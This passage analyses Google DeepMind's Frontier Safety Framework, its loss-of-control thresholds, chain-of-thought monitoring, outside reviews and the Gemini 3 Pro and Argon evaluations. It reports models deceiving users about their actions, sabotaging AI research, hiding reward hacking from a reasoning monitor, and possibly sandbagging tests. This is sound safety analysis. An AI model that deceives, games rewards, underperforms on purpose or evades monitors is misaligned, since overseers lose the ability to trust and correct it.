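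At level 1, a model has enough of both that, without added safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. At level 2, Google could not rule this out even when monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including the notes it writes while working on a problem. Both versions define these levels the same way.

Version 3.0 kept both thresholds but changed the text around them. Version 2.0 had titled the section "Deceptive Alignment" and defined the risk as AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Version 3.0 describes the risk more broadly, as agents that are "potentially misaligned and can become difficult to control", which does not require intent to deceive. It also calls the whole section "illustrative only" and attaches no risk acceptance criteria to the thresholds, so a model could reach either one without breaking any stated condition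 for release.

Google also changed how it describes the safeguard for level 1, an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Version 3.0 calls such a monitor "one possible mitigation", whereas version 2.0 called it "an effective mitigation". Version 3.0 also says that Google may apply it in high-stakes internal deployments, while the table in version 2.0 referred to high-stakes deployments in general.

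Version 3.0 also drops a passage on safety cases, a less noticeable cut that may matter more. In version 2.0, Google expected developers to write a safety case showing that a model could be deployed safely even if it were trying to undermine human control. The safety case could argue either that the model was incapable of serious damage or that a monitor would catch it. To support the second claim, developers would run "control evaluations", which test whether the monitor catches a model that behaves maliciously. Once neither argument held, the model had reached level 2. Dropping the passage removed the only practical test for when monitoring was no longer enough.

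The new material is mostly in the section on ML R&D. A safety case for a model at an ML R&D CCL has to cover how likely misalignment is and what it could lead to, including any evidence that the model tends to misbehave. Google also noted that securing the weights protects against theft and against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Google did extend its treatment of misaligned models, as the press reported, but only for models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research.

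### Caution or retreat?

Google explains the softer wording by saying that the field is young and its approach will probably change a great deal. That defence is reasonable, because nobody had a well-tested way to measure whether a model could undermine human control. A firm threshold built on poor tests could block a safe model or, worse, clear a dangerous one. Google may also have had a legal reason to be careful, because the EU code and, soon afterwards, California's law gave its published promises more weight.

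The earlier commitment was also less firm than its most quotable phrase suggests, so removing it was closer to dropping a plan than breaking a rule. Google DeepMind had called the section exploratory in version 2.0 as well. Elsewhere in that document, it wrote only that monitoring "may be applied" and that it expected the safety cases "looking forward".

Still, uncertainty about a risk is not a good reason to drop evaluations that could reveal more about it. Google could have called its thresholds provisional and kept the control evaluations, which would have been informative even if the thresholds were in the wrong place. It could also have set provisional acceptance criteria, as it did for manipulation, which it likewise called exploratory.

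The shift to ML R&D makes up for some of this. A misaligned model that does a company's AI research is probably the most dangerous kind, since it could influence its successors. But a model could be good at hiding its actions and only moderately good at research, and version 3.0 would not require a review of it. Overall, Google strengthened its commitment for the models it worried about most but weakened it for the rest. In version 3.1, it merged the two subjects and added a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

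### What the Gemini tests found

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro against the instrumental reasoning thresholds despite the "illustrative" label. It relied on work by Phuong and colleagues (2025), who argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The stealth challenges require a model to reach a forbidden goal without arousing suspicion, while the situational awareness challenges test whether it understands facts about its own set-up, for instance that a setting prevents it from finishing its task.

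Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge. The model solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges, results broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached level 1 and therefore could not have reached level 2.

These tests measure what a model is able to do. The results on how it tends to behave were less reassuring. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", such as misleading a user or developer about actions it had taken. Google's experts agreed that this could occasionally happen in real use, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Other testing found that it was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research,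 though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

In *Gemini 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly saw no frontier safety problem with the model but considered it "seriously misaligned in many ways", because it seemed to pursue its training objectives at the expense of the actual conversation. Both judgements can be true for now. But Google's reassurance depends on the model's limited capabilities, so it gets weaker with each more capable model unless the tendency to deceive also declines.

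By October 2026, Google was assessing models' tendencies more directly. Its Gemini 4 Argon report includes an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk and a separate assessment of the model's alignment, which covers cheating and overreach.

### Can a monitor rely on a model's written reasoning?

The only safeguard that version 3.0 proposes for level 1 depends on the chain of thought being readable and reasonably honest. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of the reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. These ratings do not establish that the transcripts included everything that mattered, least of all in the rare cases where a model had reason to conceal something.

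Google later found evidence that training can create such a gap. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the Argon report on what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

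Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better when it was behaving worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had computed training rewards without using the reasoning, apart from a length penalty and some minor exceptions. That should help, but it cannot guarantee complete reasoning, since the model in the experiment failed to mention about one hack in nine even at the start.

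Models may also differ in how much they can control what they write. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

This safeguard works only while people can read a model's reasoning, and Google DeepMind warned in the Gemini 3 Pro report that this ability may be fragile. Version 3.0 had already stated that a model able to reason in ways nobody can monitor may need additional safeguards.

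In hindsight, Google was right to stop calling this kind of monitoring "an effective mitigation" without qualification. But the same evidence makes the rest of its approach look inadequate, because version 3.0 names no safeguard for a model at level 2.

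## What did outside reviewers say, and what happened when Google applied the framework?

Outside reviewers have mostly compared Google with other AI companies. The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), appeared in December 2025, while version 3.0 was in force. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google, on 65 weighted criteria. For every company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute any single judgement.

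The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Under this approach, a company first states how much risk it will tolerate, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets pairs of measurable limits. For example, it might decide that once a model answers 60% of a set of hard virology questions correctly, its filters must block 99.9% of dangerous biology requests. If the filters fall short, the company pauses. Google's framework has a similar if-then structure, but Google sets no such figures, and the only safeguard it grades in advance is security.

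Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry on each criterion. The answer was 54%, and the gap was widest in governance:

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
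| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Every company, Google included, scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Google scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer, as did every other company except Anthropic, G42, Cohere and Microsoft. Most companies did very badly on looking for risks they had not already thought of. Most also had little to offer against loss of control beyond research plans, and the same is true of version 3.0.

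These scores measure written promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they warn that companies may do more or less than they write down. Google sometimes does more than its framework requires. For example, it has outside groups probe its models without a fixed script, which can reveal unexpected risks.

Other reviews are less useful for judging version 3.0. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the same twelve companies' policies share without grading them, so it shows that Google's use of capability thresholds is normal for the industry but not whether that norm is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) still lists a cyber autonomy threshold that Google had removed two months earlier, so that part reflects version 2.0. A LessWrong post, *DeepMind's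 "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, is about version 1.0. The post also criticizes other companies, calling OpenAI's thresholds far too high and noting that Meta had no comparable policy at the time.

### Are nuclear power and aviation a fair yardstick?

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

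Google has hardly any data on AI-assisted attacks, whereas nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they think the lack of experience calls for more caution. Other industries learned from their accidents, but some AI accidents could be too large or too permanent to learn from. Unlike reactor parts, a model might also hide dangerous abilities during testing.

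The comparison is fairer for some criteria than for others. A company can choose how much risk to tolerate without any data, but it needs data to check a model against that limit. Even a combination of the industry's best practices scores only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Google has less excuse for weak governance, because appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no accident statistics.

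### Vague thresholds

Stelling and colleagues object that companies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions to them. Both words are central to version 3.0. Google answers that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so its judgements will be partly subjective.

The best defence of this approach is that a figure could suggest false precision. If Google set the threshold at 100 additional expected deaths a year, its staff's estimates could still be wrong by a factor of ten, and a team eager to launch could settle on estimates just below the threshold.

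Still, a rough figure for "severe" would let outsiders see when Google had changed its threshold. California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic" with numbers, and Google could do the same for "severe" while admitting that its estimates are uncertain.

### Self-assessment

Google's staff choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also brought in outside specialist groups that chose their own methods, and it considered their findings when deciding whether the model had reached a critical capability level (CCL). It reported that the groups confirmed that its approach was effective.

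Google did not name the outside groups that tested the model. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model objected that nobody could tell whether the testers were trustworthy, and that known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release. Google has good reason to keep some results secret, particularly on weapons, but that hardly explains withholding the names. Google also decides when to involve outsiders and what to do with their findings. A fixed rule, such as one requiring outside review of every safety case, would be a stronger check.

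### Who can stop a release?

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Version 3.0 also leaves this unclear, referring only to an "appropriate governance function".

In Google's defence, a company can have a working chain of command without publishing it. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The EU code also requires companies to set out who is responsible for what, so regulators may know more than the public does. But the public cannot tell whether the people who approve a launch are independent of those who want it.

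It has also become less clear which part of the company applies the rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This may only mean that the rules now bind the whole company, but it leaves open whether the laboratory that builds the models also judges them.

### Legal force

Shortly before version 3.0 came out, a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it was to hold Google to a voluntary promise. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. The activist group PauseAI published the letter, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google had already rejected such claims as "inaccurate" and promised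 a fuller technical report later, Fortune reported. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the safety information in the model's six-page model card "meager".

Google and the lawmakers disagreed about how much a company had to publish and when, so both could claim to be right. The lawmakers could embarrass Google, but the Seoul commitments gave them no means of enforcement.

SB 53 has since given frameworks like Google's some legal force in California. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million fine is trivial for Google, so the embarrassment of an official finding would probably matter more. The law may also discourage companies from making precise commitments, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is harder to break.

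### What version 3.1 changed

Google released version 3.1 without a new announcement and added a note to the September 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues. A GovAI member, writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and called it a meaningful improvement but found external accountability still limited.

The reviewer particularly liked Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), Google's new lower thresholds for CBRN and for stealth and situational awareness. A TCL marks a risk in its own right, unlike an alert threshold, but a model that reaches one does not need a safety case.

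The reviewer also welcomed security level 2+, which Google now recommends for all misuse CCLs. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks for tampering with training data, and round-the-clock incident response. The recommendation partly addresses the criticism that level 2 was too low for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But Google can still accept weaker security if its competitors do.

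Google's treatment of misalignment became firmer in some ways and weaker in others. The new TCL has almost the same definition as the first instrumental reasoning threshold in version 3.0, but Google no longer calls it illustrative. A model that reaches it will undergo periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk use inside Google, and must meet acceptance criteria. However, Google moved this threshold from the critical tier to the lower one, so it does not trigger a safety case. Google also removed the second threshold, which covered models that could undermine control even while monitored. The reviewer called the TCL's definition "notably vague" and could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

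Version 3.1 also made it easier to avoid a full reassessment. Under version 3.0, Google reassessed a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Google now does so only if it also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids some unnecessary testing, but staff have to judge how dangerous an improvement is before they have fully tested it. Google may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

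The new governance section is one paragraph long and does not explain what happens when internal teams disagree. Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed". The reviewer contrasted this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

The switch from a yearly update to a yearly review is reasonable in itself, since a good rule does not have to change every year. The review has to cover both whether Google followed the framework and whether its rules are still suitable. A published summary would give outsiders something to check, but Google has not promised one.

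### Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0

Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the CCLs, including those for manipulation and misalignment. It ran its full set of CBRN tests on a slightly earlier version of the model and made limited further checks on the final one.

In the CBRN tests, the model's answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail an attacker would need. Its nuclear answers were also generally actionable, but added little to what was already on the web. Outside testers found that it could save technically trained people time, but that less trained people got minimal help and were sometimes worse off. For radiological and nuclear risks, testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google considered all of this consistent with its own results.

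The finding about trained users deserves more attention than Google gave it. The CBRN threshold covers attackers with low to medium resources, who could include a trained biologist with little money. Google argued that saving such people time would not add enough expected harm to matter. That may be true, but it depends on how many of them would otherwise give up, which is very hard to estimate.

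The cyber results were closer to the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of tests designed for experienced professionals. In a newer set of 13, it solved none from start to finish. Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and kept its cyber safeguards in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had already reached an alert threshold under version 2.0.

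Alerts are meant to come early, so repeated alerts do not mean that Google set the threshold badly. But the tests gave a poor idea of how close the model was to the critical capability level. It had solved nearly all of the older challenges, and it would have scored zero on the newer ones whether it had almost solved several or made no progress on any.

Google tested machine learning research ability with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models, especially on a task about scaling laws (which predict how a model's performance changes with its size and training) and another about making training code more efficient. Its overall score was still substantially below the alert threshold.

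### Gemini 4 Argon under version 3.1

Google announced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that the first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Both Kovacs and Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that this group got the model without its cyber guardrails. The model had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

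On 13 October, a second post by Kavukcuoglu announced Argon's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

The restricted release does not show that Google thought Argon had reached the cyber CCL. Version 3.1 does not require a staged release at any threshold, and a company might give defenders early access just so they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

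For the Fairwind users, Google had to rely on vetting for much of the protection that filters normally provide. That makes sense, because a filter that stops attackers from looking for vulnerabilities also hinders people trying to fix them. But someone who stole a defender's account might get a capable hacking assistant with no cyber guardrails. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on how carefully Google chooses these users and monitors their accounts.

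Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the cyber and CBRN safeguards, including how well they resist jailbreaks. Google assessed the model separately against the CBRN CCL and the new, lower CBRN threshold. It also considered whether Argon might recognise that it was being tested and deliberately underperform, in which case a low score would not be reassuring.

For ML R&D, Google considered what was happening in AI research as well as test scores. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. These findings suggest that Argon had not reached either ML R&D CCL.

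The two findings are compatible because speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes only 27% less time. Almost all the remaining time goes to other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results. The overall speedup grows as AI takes over more of that work, so a finding of no significant acceleration could quickly become outdated. Outsiders would struggle to notice the change, because the best evidence is in Google's own records of how its researchers work.
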